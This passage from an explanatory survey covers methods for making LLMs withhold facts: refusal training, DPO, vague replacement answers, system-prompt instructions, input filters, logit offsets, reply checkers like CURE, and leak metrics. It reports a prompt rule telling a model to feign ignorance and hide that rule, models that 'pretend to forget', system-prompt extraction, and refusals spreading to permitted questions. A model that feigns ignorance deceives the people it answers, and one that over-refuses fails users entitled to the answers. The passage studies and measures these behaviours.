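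$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(r \mid x)}{P_0(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(r \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Each step therefore makes the refusal more likely and the old answer less likely, with a strength of $\sigma(-m)$ that starts at one half and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

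Because the margin is relative to the original model, training can slow down too early. Suppose the probability of Orla's refusal rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 while that of "Fenwick Labs" falls from 0.90 to 0.09. The ratio between them has changed by a factor of 1,000. With $\beta = 1$, the strength is now about 0.001 and training on this question has almost stopped, even though Orla would give this refusal in only one conversation in a hundred. Nine replies in ten would be neither the refusal nor "Fenwick Labs", and possibly another company's name. With $\beta = 0.1$, the strength is still about 0.33.

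Published results for DPO vary widely. In *Learning to Refuse*, which used $\beta = 0.1$, DPO with a retain loss cut accuracy on questions about protected people by only 32%, while plain "I don't know" training cut it by 90%. Yuan and colleagues found that DPO hid the facts about as well as "I don't know" training did, but the model also became nearly useless on questions about other people. The results probably differ because the two papers used different training settings.

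### Refusals that spread

Over-refusal is the main weakness of both methods. A model that has learned to refuse questions about one person or company starts refusing questions about others. Orla might decline to say who built ChatGPT, or even who owns the bank.

Yuan and colleagues measured this in Llama 3 8B, using real people about whom the model already answered questions well. They trained it to refuse 20 questions about each of 20 people. Another 20 people served as the retain set, and the researchers used a further 20, absent from training, to test whether the refusals had spread. Higher is better in every column of the table, and the last row shows their own remedy.

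| Method | Forgetting | Utility on other people | Short trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.304 | 0.615 | 0.511 |
| DPO with a retain loss | 0.857 | 0.000 | 0.086 |
| "I don't know" with a retain loss | 0.821 | 0.000 | 0.248 |
| "I don't know" with answer preservation | 0.824 | 0.531 | 0.336 |

The utility score is a harmonic mean of several measures, so it falls close to zero if any one of them does. The zeros therefore don't mean that the models refused every question. Still, Yuan and colleagues report that these models treated the other people almost exactly like the protected ones.

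A retain loss raises the probability of the right answer but contains no term that pushes refusals down. It also spreads its effort over every token in an answer, although the choice between answering and refusing happens mostly at the first. Yuan and colleagues therefore replaced it with an answer preservation loss, which compares the two replies directly on retain questions:

$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R,\; r\in R}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r \mid x)}{P_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

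Its gradient pushes the refusal down and the right answer up, with strength

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(P_\theta(y \mid x)/P_\theta(r \mid x)\right)^{\beta}}$$

For the question "Who built ChatGPT?" with $\beta = 1$, when "OpenAI" has a probability of 0.90 and a refusal 0.0001, $W$ is about 0.0001 and the loss has almost no effect. If refusals begin to spread, so that the refusal rises to 0.30 and "OpenAI" drops to 0.60, $W$ rises to a third and the loss has a much larger effect.

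This restored most of the model's utility on other people without weakening the forgetting. It didn't fully protect answers to short factual questions, which resemble those in the forget set and are common among a bank's customers. It also became less effective with repeated use. After nine rounds on TOFU, each removing another tenth of the data, utility had dropped almost to zero because so little retain data remained. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set largely fixed the problem, and Fenwick Labs could do the same if other operators made similar requests.

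A later method did better still, although on different topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" about several historical subjects, then tested it on 400 questions about neighbouring subjects, each in ten wordings. Refusals and garbled refusals made up 4.2% of the 4,000 replies. The rate varied by subject and was 0.5% for space missions but 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars. The 400 questions were also in the retain set during training, so the rate might be higher on new ones. Replacing "No idea" with "Don't know that" also produced complete forgetting, which suggests the exact wording of a refusal matters little.

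### Naming the subject of the refusal

An earlier remedy, the name-aware unlearning framework (NAUF) proposed in *Learning to Refuse* (2024), includes the person's name in the refusal, as in "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]." A reply like "I don't know" is the same for every person, so it doesn't help the model learn whom to protect.

NAUF also makes training examples by swapping names between questions. For a protected person, it takes a question about someone else, such as the nationality of the poet Robert Burns, puts in the protected name and adds a refusal. For a person in the retain set, it swaps names in the same way but uses the original model's answer to the new question. The model is then trained on similar questions where only the name determines whether it should refuse or answer.

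The tests used 466 people about whom Llama 3 8B could answer questions accurately, and a tenth of these people were protected. All the methods below used a KL term to limit changes on the retain set.

| Training | Fall in accuracy on protected people | Accuracy kept on other people |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 96.2% | 52.0% |
| DPO | 22.5% | 87.4% |
| Name-aware refusals | 94.4% | 63.8% |
| Name-aware refusals and swapped names | 93.7% | 67.8% |

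A one-third loss of accuracy on other people is still large. With an ordinary retain loss in place of the KL term, NAUF kept 76.3% of that accuracy but reduced accuracy on protected people by only 81.1%. With neither term, it kept less than 0.1% of its accuracy on other people.

Training used only as many retain questions as forget questions in each pass through the data. When 1% of the people were protected, the model therefore trained on very few questions it should answer, and it kept only 28.5% of its accuracy on everyone else. Orla's forget set has 90 questions, so Fenwick Labs should use far more than 90 retain questions.

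For Orla, NAUF's refusals should mention the subject of the question instead of the name, as in "I can't share which company built me." A question about Robert Burns already contains his name, so repeating it reveals nothing, but "I can't help with inquiries about Fenwick Labs" would answer the customer's question. The swaps still work, so "Who built ChatGPT?" becomes "Who built you?" with a refusal, and "Which institute are you affiliated with?" becomes a question about ChatGPT that the original model answers.

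### Answers that leave the fact out

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on relevant but deliberately vague answers instead of refusals. For example, when asked how fans can contact Priya Gupta, the original model gives an email address. A suitable replacement answer is that fans can use conventional electronic channels.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the training data. It rewrites each question in four ways: with different phrasing, added context, noise, and different logic, such as asking for the parts of an email address. It then writes a vague answer to each version, checks the answer for sensitive information, and starts again if it finds any. ReLearn also turns the answers into sentences to complete and mixes in general questions. The training is ordinary fine-tuning with a retain loss and a KL term.

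The main tests used Llama 2 7B. On a set of invented private details, ReLearn was scored as forgetting 88% of the target facts and retaining 74% of the others. NPO with a retain loss scored 99% and 45%, and its answers to questions about forgotten facts rated 1.1 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.1 for ReLearn. On TOFU, ReLearn forgot 81% and retained 98%. Three volunteers also rated ReLearn's answers far more relevant and fluent than NPO's, though slightly weaker at forgetting.

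These results show that training on a written replacement produces better conversation than lowering the probability of the original answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues compared ReLearn only with variants of gradient ascent and NPO, so the results don't show whether a vague answer works better than a refusal. Their forgetting score also counts any answer that contradicts the true one as a success, even if it names an invented maker.

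For Orla, a vague answer could be "A team of AI specialists built me." This reads naturally, but such an answer can easily reveal a little too much. For example, "A small company that works with a research institute" omits both names but still narrows the search considerably.

### How far the model has to move

A November 2026 study of models that handle both images and text helps explain why refusals reduce utility so much. In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues judged each training target by two properties. The first is how much private information the target still contains, which they measured by training a fresh model on it and testing what that model learned. The second is the target's distance from the original model's own output, measured as a KL divergence. When they varied the strength of two existing methods, targets with more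 private information led to worse forgetting, and more distant targets led to lower utility.

Refusals contain almost no private information, but they are far from what the model would normally say. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on "I don't know" answers cut recall of the targeted text facts from 83% to under 1%, but it also cut recall of the facts the model should have kept from 84% to 52% and made the model worse at describing pictures. With UNDIAL, whose target starts from the model's own output, recall was 76% for the facts to keep and 34% for the targeted facts. A new method from Gu and colleagues creates its targets by switching off the model's strongest internal responses to the names in a question and its answer. With this method, recall was 66% for the facts to keep and 8% for the targeted facts.

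Similarly, if a target allows Orla only one kind of reply, its KL divergence from the original model is at least $-\log P_0$, where $P_0$ is the original model's probability of giving that kind of reply. "I'm the bank's assistant" had a probability of 0.03 in the earlier example, so the divergence is at least 3.5. For a refusal with an original probability of 0.0001, the divergence is at least 9.2. By this measure, a neutral description should do less damage than a refusal.

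Naming a better-known AI company, which started at a probability of 0.04, requires a distance of only 3.2 from the original model. This distance is a poor guide to what an assistant should say, although it predicts side effects well.

### Making the refusal last

Users who get a refusal often ask again. *Unlearners Can Lie* tested the effect of asking twice, using questions about hazardous biology. A model trained first with RMU and then on "I don't know" replies refused 63% of the questions the first time, but refused both times in only 26% of cases.

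The paper's remedy, ReVa, replaces RMU's random direction with the direction that appears in the model's activations when it refuses, which the researchers extracted from 20 refused prompts. The model then refused 61% of the questions the first time they were asked and 45% both times. When the researchers applied ReVa after a different unlearning method, the figures were 64% and 63%. ReVa took about six minutes to train, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" training with answer preservation.

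Forgetting and refusal can also be trained with separate losses. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses one loss to suppress the words of the answer, a second to teach selective refusal by imitating a version of the model prompted to act ignorant, and a third to protect other answers. Fenwick Labs could do something similar by applying NPO to the marked names and fine-tuning on a chosen refusal.

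### Models that write out their reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training a replacement answer may leave that reasoning unchanged. Orla might write "The user wants to know my developer, which is Fenwick Labs" and then reply "I don't know." Hiding the reasoning from customers would help, but the name would still be in the bank's logs and could reappear in the final answer.

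*R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) added written reasoning to TOFU's 4,000 questions, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the result, and then compared three kinds of "I don't know" training. Answer IDK replaces only the final answer with "I don't know" and doesn't train on the reasoning. Direct IDK replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know". Reasoned IDK replaces the reasoning with a plausible train of thought that becomes uncertain and ends without an answer.

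The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Yoon and colleagues scored the reasoning by matching each original step with the most similar new one, because a model can rearrange its steps without forgetting anything. They also used GPT-4o to look for hints of the answer.

| Training | Share of TOFU to forget | Answer forgotten | Reasoning forgotten | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer IDK | 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
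| Direct IDK | 1% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Reasoned IDK | 1% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Answer IDK | 10% | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Direct IDK | 10% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Reasoned IDK | 10% | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

The problem is clearest with Answer IDK on the small forget set, where unlearning would look very successful from the final answers alone, but the reasoning had barely changed. Among the replacement-answer methods, Reasoned IDK had the highest average of the three scores at every forget set size, but also the lowest utility. On the largest forget set, gradient ascent on the reasoning alone had a higher average than Reasoned IDK, 0.45 compared with 0.40.

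Turning off a model's reasoning can also bring back a forgotten fact. With normal reasoning, the Direct IDK model appeared to have forgotten everything after four passes through the data. When Yoon and colleagues forced it to skip its reasoning, its answers again overlapped heavily with the forgotten ones. Operators sometimes limit reasoning to save money, so Fenwick Labs would have to test Orla with and without reasoning.

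*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in models that also handle images. Existing methods either left substantial leaks in the reasoning or badly damaged the model's ability to reason.

GUARD gets much better results on R-TOFU by training the model to give a complete replacement response. Another model rewrites the original model's revealing reasoning into a natural passage that doesn't disclose the fact and ends in a refusal. Yan and colleagues first train a short string of artificial tokens that steers the unchanged model towards these passages. They then train the model to behave the same way without the string.

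With 5% of TOFU to forget, GUARD scored 0.84 for answers and 0.62 for reasoning, while refusal training scored 0.42 and 0.23. A version of RMU for reasoning models forgot even more, at 0.96 and 0.93, but its replies fell apart. On a 0-to-1 scale for fluent replies without made-up facts, it scored 0.02 and GUARD scored 0.85. When Yan and colleagues supervised only the final answer during the first stage, the reasoning score dropped to 0.14. (Their table appears to have the labels for this test the wrong way round, but the text and the numbers agree.)

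GUARD's refusals were less steady under persistent questioning. Over three turns, the answer score fell only to 0.78, but the reply quality score fell from 0.85 to 0.68. If Orla is a reasoning model, Fenwick Labs will need a passage of reasoning as well as a reply for each of its 90 forget questions, and the reasoning can't mention the name Orla is supposed to withhold.

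## Withholding the fact without changing the weights

The bank doesn't have to wait for Fenwick Labs to train anything. The software goes through several steps between a customer's question and the reply, and an engineer can block the maker's name at any of them without changing Orla's weights.

Suppose a customer types "Who built you?" on the bank's website. A filter may inspect the question first. The software then places the question after the bank's system prompt, together with any stored notes about the customer. The model generates the reply one token at a time, and the software can intervene in the choice of each token. A final check may block or change the reply before the customer sees it.

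An instruction or a filter can withhold the name for one operator without a second set of weights, and an engineer can undo it in minutes. Fenwick Labs presumably wants the assistant on its own website to say that it is Orla, so if it trained the name out of a model for the bank, it would have to maintain both versions.

### Instructions to feign ignorance

The easiest option is to add an instruction to the system prompt. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, wrote elaborate instructions of this kind to withhold information about ten famous people, including Stephen King and Warren Buffett, with a different version for each model. The version for a small Qwen3 model has a rule headed "Feign Complete Ignorance", which requires the model to claim not to know the person and to hide the instruction. The version for GPT-OSS-20B lists aliases, such as "Oracle of Omaha" for Buffett. The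 model must work out the answer privately, compare both the question and the answer with the list, and block the reply if either matches. Checking the answer helps with questions that lead to a listed person without naming them.

The instructions served as a baseline for Cortex, a training method that teaches a model to behave as if an instruction were still in the prompt. The table shows, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much of the correct answers the replies contained. The model should still answer the related questions, which are fill-in-the-blank questions about neighbouring subjects.

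| Method | Qwen2.5-14B: ten people (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-14B: related questions (higher is better) | GPT-OSS-20B: ten people (lower is better) | GPT-OSS-20B: related questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1 | 76.8 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.5 | 47.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.6 | 73.2 | 48.1 | 52.0 |
| DPO | 53.6 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 45.3 |
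| Cortex | 31.1 | 61.1 | 1.8 | 35.8 |

On plain questions, the instruction hid the facts better than any of these training methods, but it also substantially lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on related questions. Gradient ascent had almost no effect here, although it has severely damaged models in other tests, so the comparison probably understates what training can do. The test also included no attempts to trick the model, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower score doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

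Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder instruction in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, and it did much worse. They told Llama 3.1 8B that it knew "absolutely nothing about" certain TOFU authors. The leak rate fell from 98% to 59% on direct questions but rose from 16% to 22% on indirect questions, which leave out the author's name. One possible reason is that the instruction contained the name, which made it easier to connect an indirect question to the right person.

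That is a good reason to keep "Fenwick Labs" out of the bank's system prompt. The instruction "Never say that Fenwick Labs built you" puts the name into every conversation, where a customer can read it by getting the model to repeat its instructions. "Don't discuss which company built you" doesn't reveal the name, and it also leads to an honest refusal.

### Marked terms

An earlier idea was to mark the forbidden fact in the prompt and train the model once to respect the marks. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, put the term to forget between two special markers. If the marked term is "Paris" and the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model should reply "forgot". If the marked term is "Japan", it should answer as usual. With $u$ as the marked term, $x$ as the question and $y$ as the normal answer, training minimises

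$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{match}} \log P_\theta(\text{“forgot”} \mid u, x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{no match}} \log P_\theta(y \mid u, x)$$

This does change the weights, but only to teach the general habit. Afterwards, an operator can mark new terms without further training and can omit the marks for its own staff.

Llama 2 7B learned to reply "forgot" from training on questions about real authors. On new questions of the same kind, it gave that reply to 85% of the questions where it should have, and answered 80% of the others correctly. An ordinary instruction with five examples scored 90% and 25% on the same two measures. On general world facts, the trained model still withheld 92% of the marked answers but answered only 43% of the other questions correctly, so it would withhold far too much for a bank.

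Takashiro and colleagues also looked inside the trained models and found that the correct answer appeared in the middle layers and persisted until the last layer, where "forgot" replaced it. They describe this as pretending to forget.

### Filtering the question

A filter can act before the model processes a question. ECO, a 2024 method, uses a classifier to recognise questions about the forbidden subject, then corrupts the input so that the model can't answer properly. In tests by Kim and colleagues, ECO cut the leak rate from 98% to 13% on direct questions, but only from 16% to 14% on indirect ones.

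The filter can miss indirect requests for the fact. In one of their examples, the forbidden fact is the profession of a fictitious author's father, but the question asks about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", so there is no name for the filter to catch. Similarly, a filter that recognises "Who built you?" would probably let through "Draft an email to our supplier and sign it with your full product name". Corrupted input can also produce broken replies, which would look worse on a bank's website than a refusal.

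### Changing the token scores

The software can next withhold the fact when it picks a token. It could forbid "Fen" after any question, but then Orla couldn't direct a customer to a branch on Fenchurch Street if that name starts with the same token. Orla might also reveal the company's name anyway by spelling it one letter at a time.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, adjust the scores according to the question. They take two copies of a smaller model and train one of them to forget. The difference between the two copies' scores then serves as a correction for the large model. If $z_v$ is the large model's score for token $v$, and $s_v$ and $s'_v$ are the scores from the untrained and trained small copies, the service uses

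$$z^{\text{out}}_v = z_v + \alpha\,(s'_v - s_v)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability for each token by a ratio and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P^{\text{out}}(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P_{s'}(v)}{P_s(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For a question about mortgages, the two small copies should give nearly the same probabilities, so the ratio is close to one and Orla answers as before. For "Who built you?", suppose training has cut the probability of "Fen" in the small model from 0.80 to 0.01 and raised the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. With $\alpha = 1$, Orla's probability for "Fen" falls from 0.92 to about 0.03. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it falls only to 0.37, and with $\alpha = 2$ it falls below 0.0001.

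During training, the loss applies to the combined output of the large and small models, but only one copy of the small model changes. Any loss from the earlier sections works, including gradient ascent. Huang and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, with Llama 2 7B as the small model, and compared the result with training the large model directly. They tuned both methods until the replies overlapped with the forgotten answers about as much as a retrained model's did. The score on questions about real authors fell from 85 to 75 with the offset and to 52 with direct training. Direct training did better on the remaining fictitious authors, where the score fell from 96 to 51, compared with 41 with the offset.

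The strength $\alpha$ is hard to set. When asked for the genre of an author who writes about geology, the system still gave the right answer at $\alpha = 0.5$, the familiar fluent but false replacement ("mythology") at 1, and gibberish at 5.

The method also runs three models for every token. In this experiment the two small copies together had more weights than the model they were correcting, although the extra computation becomes relatively smaller as the main model grows. The bank could use the method only if Fenwick Labs gave it access to the full token scores, and Huang and colleagues noted in 2024 that commercial providers were starting to restrict such access. Fenwick Labs already has the scores, but it also owns the weights, so it could train Orla directly.

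### Checking the finished reply

A check on the reply doesn't have to anticipate how customers will phrase the question. The simplest kind searches the reply for "Fenwick" and, if it finds the name, sends a refusal instead. This takes almost no compute and catches the most obvious leaks. But it would also stop Orla from summarising a news story about Fenwick Labs that a customer had pasted in, and it would miss a reply that described Fenwick as "a small lab that works with the Northgate Institute".

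Kim and colleagues built a more discerning check called CURE. For Orla, it would work as follows.

1. The original model drafts a reply, "I'm Orla, and Fenwick Labs built me." The customer doesn't see it.
2. The software compares the question and the draft with a database of forbidden facts and retrieves the closest matches. It uses BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Here it should find the entry about Orla's developer.
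3. The software attaches a corrector to the model, a small set of extra weights that it uses only for checking and rewriting. The corrected model reads the question, the draft and the retrieved facts, and computes scores for "Yes" (there is a leak) and "No".
4. If $\sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$ is above a chosen threshold, the model writes a new reply without the forbidden information. Otherwise the customer gets the draft unchanged.

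The corrector was trained on about 45,000 examples, in which the same draft could count as a leak or not depending on the facts listed with it, so it learned to compare a reply with a list that can change without retraining. A second round of training made the corrector favour the safe reply over the leaking draft. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the same procedure without a trained corrector gave 32% correct answers. The first round of training cut that to 2.4% and the second to 1.3%.

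The main test used 400 direct questions about TOFU authors and five indirect versions of each. GPT-4o judged whether each reply leaked information the model was supposed to withhold. The last column measures how well replies matched the correct answers for authors whose information the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Leak rate, direct | Leak rate, indirect | Score on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
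| Original model | 98.3% | 15.6% | 99.5 |
| Instruction | 58.5% | 22.4% | 86.5 |
| ECO | 12.8% | 13.9% | 98.0 |
| RMU | 4.0% | 14.6% | 99.1 |
| NPO | 8.5% | 3.2% | 48.6 |
| CURE | 2.3% | 4.8% | 99.5 |

CURE was the only method here with low leak rates on both kinds of question and no loss elsewhere. It leaked less than the reference model, which leaked 23.8% of the facts on direct questions because some are easy to guess. A model with no training data about an author from Baku, for example, may still answer that the city's rich history inspired him. However, CURE's corrector was trained on other TOFU authors, so the test material was similar to its training data. The indirect questions were also fairly mild, since they left out the author's name but didn't call for the answer backwards or in code.

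CURE has the clearest advantage when the list of unlearning requests keeps growing. Over 20 successive requests, NPO ruined the model after the first few, and with RMU the model's utility fell to about 75% of the original. With CURE, utility and leak rate hardly changed. If a second bank wanted Orla to conceal other details, Fenwick Labs would only need to add entries to the database.

The search in step 2 may be a weak point. If a customer asks which city Orla's maker is based in, the draft will contain the city, but the database may contain only the company's name. The draft and the database entry share few words, so the search could miss the connection unless someone has also listed the city.

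Fenwick Labs would also have to change what the corrector writes. In one published example, the forbidden fact is that an author's father is a civil engineer. CURE's rewritten replies said he was an artist in one case and a chef in another. If the corrector did the same with Orla's replies, Orla would name a false maker, so the corrector would need new training examples that contain a refusal.

CURE also gave clues to the right answers in the multiple-choice test by avoiding them. On hazardous biology, it picked one of the offered options 97% of the time but the right one only 0.08% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%.

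CURE took 1.32 times as long as the original model on the TOFU test, compared with 1.38 times for ECO. Rewriting could double the time for a reply, but the model only rewrites when it detects a leak, and few of a bank's customers will ask about Fenwick Labs. Customers may notice another delay, because a reply that needs checking has to stay hidden until it is complete, while many assistants show each word as the model produces it.

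### Facts in the assistant's memory

Some sensitive facts never enter the weights. A customer's old address, for example, may be stored in notes in a database that the software searches before each reply. Removing the address means editing those records, which should be much easier than unlearning.

In practice, assistants are very bad at forgetting on request. For *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 long synthetic dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something. The requests cover single facts, whole categories (such as everything medical), periods of time, and conclusions the assistant could draw from other facts. Some also ask the assistant to replace an old value with a new one.

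Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the request. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall the fact in the control version, so one that never stored anything scores zero. The 1,742 test questions also check whether the system still recalls unrelated facts, whether it can learn a similar fact later, and whether tricks such as role play or yes-or-no guessing bring back the forgotten fact.

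The researchers tested six memory systems and a setup with no separate memory, in which the model receives the whole history each time. The table gives some of the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model. A request passes only if the system responds correctly to every question about it and every question about unrelated facts in that dialogue.

| System | Target forgotten | Other facts kept | Tricks resisted | Requests passed |
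|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% | 0.7% |
| LangMem | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 86.7% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| LightMem | 12.9% | 94.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Simple search over past messages | 12.5% | 64.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |

The best result was two passes out of 135 requests (1.5%), and no system did better with either of the other two underlying models. The test is strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact means failure, but the separate scores are also poor.

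Xie and colleagues found that most requests never led to a deletion. The simple search system can't delete anything, so it stores the request as another message. LightMem updates its records offline, so it can't act on a request during the conversation. Replacement requests seemed to work because the systems usually gave the new value, but the old value often remained and came back under the trick questions. DeepSeek's model, with the whole history in its prompt, withheld too much. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information.

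These are software design failures, and an engineer can fix them in a way that has no equivalent for weights. The bank could give customers a page that lists their stored facts, with a delete button that removes the original message, the extracted fact and any summary containing it. Someone could then search the database to confirm that the address is gone. Copies in logs would also need to be deleted and checked.

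### Hosted and published weights

Information about who made Orla stays in the weights, and no instruction, filter or check removes it. This objection would be decisive if Fenwick Labs published the weights. Anyone could download Orla, run it with an empty system prompt and no filters, and ask who built it. Orla would name Fenwick Labs as readily as ever. The same applies if someone steals the weights or a contractor keeps a copy. Fenwick Labs could not recall the copies or make whoever has them install CURE.

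The objection is weaker while people can reach Orla only through a hosted service. Customers can only send and read text, and every reply has to pass the bank's checks. The bank cares about how often the name reaches a customer, and on direct questions CURE leaked less than RMU or NPO, both of which change the weights. Training doesn't guarantee removal either, so a developer who changes the weights still needs to test whether the fact can be recovered from them.

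Hosting protects the fact only where the checks run. If another business uses Orla without them, it will tell that business's customers the maker's name. That is acceptable to the bank because the name is public and the bank only wants to keep it off its own website.

A check on replies would protect the woman whose address is in the weights only if Fenwick Labs ran it in every service that uses Orla, for as long as the model is in use. CURE would also need a copy of the address in its database to recognise it. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to methods that put forbidden facts in the prompt, because the developer ends up keeping a growing list of the information that people wanted gone. A company could store a scrambled fingerprint of the address instead, but that would catch only an exact match. The EDPB's sequence of stronger filters now and unlearning later seems about right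 for her address. The bank may only ever need a discreet system prompt and a check on replies, provided that Fenwick Labs doesn't share the weights.

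## How unlearning success is scored

Suppose Fenwick Labs has trained its name out of Orla's replies and has to tell the bank whether the training worked. It needs separate tests for whether Orla has stopped naming its maker, whether it behaves like a model that never learned who made it, and whether it still answers mortgage questions as well as before. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

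### Does the reply give the fact away?

The strictest test is exact match, which counts a leak only when the reply is identical to a stored answer. ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The version common in unlearning work divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the stored answer. A tester can also prompt another language model with the question, the stored answer and the reply, and have it classify whether the reply reveals the fact.

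Let the stored answer be "I was built by Fenwick Labs", which has six words.

| Orla's reply | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was built by Fenwick Labs" | 1 | 1.00 | Leak |
| "My maker is Fenwick" | 0 | 0.17 | Leak |
| "I was built by OpenAI" | 0 | 0.67 | No leak |
| "A small company with ties to the Northgate Institute" | 0 | 0.00 | Depends on its instructions |

Each test scores "My maker is Fenwick" differently, and only the judge scores it correctly. ROUGE-L also ranks the second and third replies in the wrong order, because most of the stored answer is ordinary phrasing. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A model had to forget that an invented author writes historical fiction, and it answered that she writes fantasy. The reply scored 0.8 on ROUGE-L, although it contained nothing secret.

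A ROUGE-L score above zero is weak evidence by itself that a model still has the information. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B about fictitious authors. The model scored 0.36 before training on them, presumably by echoing the questions and guessing, and 0.98 afterwards.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much a model has forgotten. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe an unlearned model that chose the wrong option in a question about flu viruses but included part of the correct option when it answered in its own words.

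For Orla, a plain search for "Fenwick" and "Northgate" will catch most leaks with little computation. A judging model can then look for hints like the one in the last row, if its instructions mention them. Someone should check a sample of the verdicts by hand, since Krishna and Jain's judge was inconsistent about indirect claims.

### Why one reply per question misleads

Most published tests use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Suppose that after training, Orla starts its reply to "Who built you?" with "I" (as in "I can't share that") with probability 0.45 and with "Fen" with probability 0.40. A greedy test would produce a refusal every time, so the measured leak rate would be zero. On the bank's website, where the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, about two in five customers who asked would see the name.

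Small leak rates also add up over many replies, as they did over the 45 wordings of a question earlier. If each reply has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent replies is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. A customer who asks 100 times, or 100 customers who each ask once, will probably get the name. A tester who samples 100 replies from the same model has a 37% chance of seeing no leak. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 replies in a row without a leak.

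*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) raised this problem early. In its tests on TOFU, unlearning appeared successful under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. It also found that a well-known model trained to forget Harry Potter still gave correct answers about the books when sampled.

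Reisizadeh and colleagues turned repeated sampling into a score, leak@k, which is the expected score of the most revealing reply out of $k$. When each reply either leaks or doesn't, leak@k is the chance of at least one leak. A tester who has sampled $n$ replies and found $c$ leaks can estimate it as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 200 sampled replies from Orla contain the name, the estimate for a customer who asks ten times is about 0.098.

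The score was applied to a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had to forget 20 authors from the TOFU benchmark. The model generated 200 replies to each of 400 questions, and a separate model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer.

| Model | Leak score, 1 reply | Leak score, 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
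| Reisizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The score increases after NPO, but much of what it counts as leakage is probably guessing. The reference model in the row above never saw these authors, yet in 128 attempts it produced the right answer to more than half of the questions, because a genre or a parent's job is easy to guess. An uninformed model would hardly ever guess "Fenwick Labs", so any leak that sampling finds for Orla is evidence that the model still has the information.

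The last method in the table repeatedly samples the model during training and adds the replies that leak to the forget set. The resulting model leaks far less than one never trained on the facts. That would suit the bank, but it means the two models behave quite differently.

Averages can hide the effect of sampling. In the same experiment, NPO leaked on 19.0% of questions with greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled replies. These averages are close because two shifts nearly cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled replies, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

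Sampling settings also affect the leak score. One common setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. The TOFU leak score hardly rose with more replies when top-p was 0.2, but rose steeply when it was 1.0. Fenwick Labs should test Orla with the settings the bank uses, and test again if the bank changes them.

### Resemblance to a model that never learned the fact

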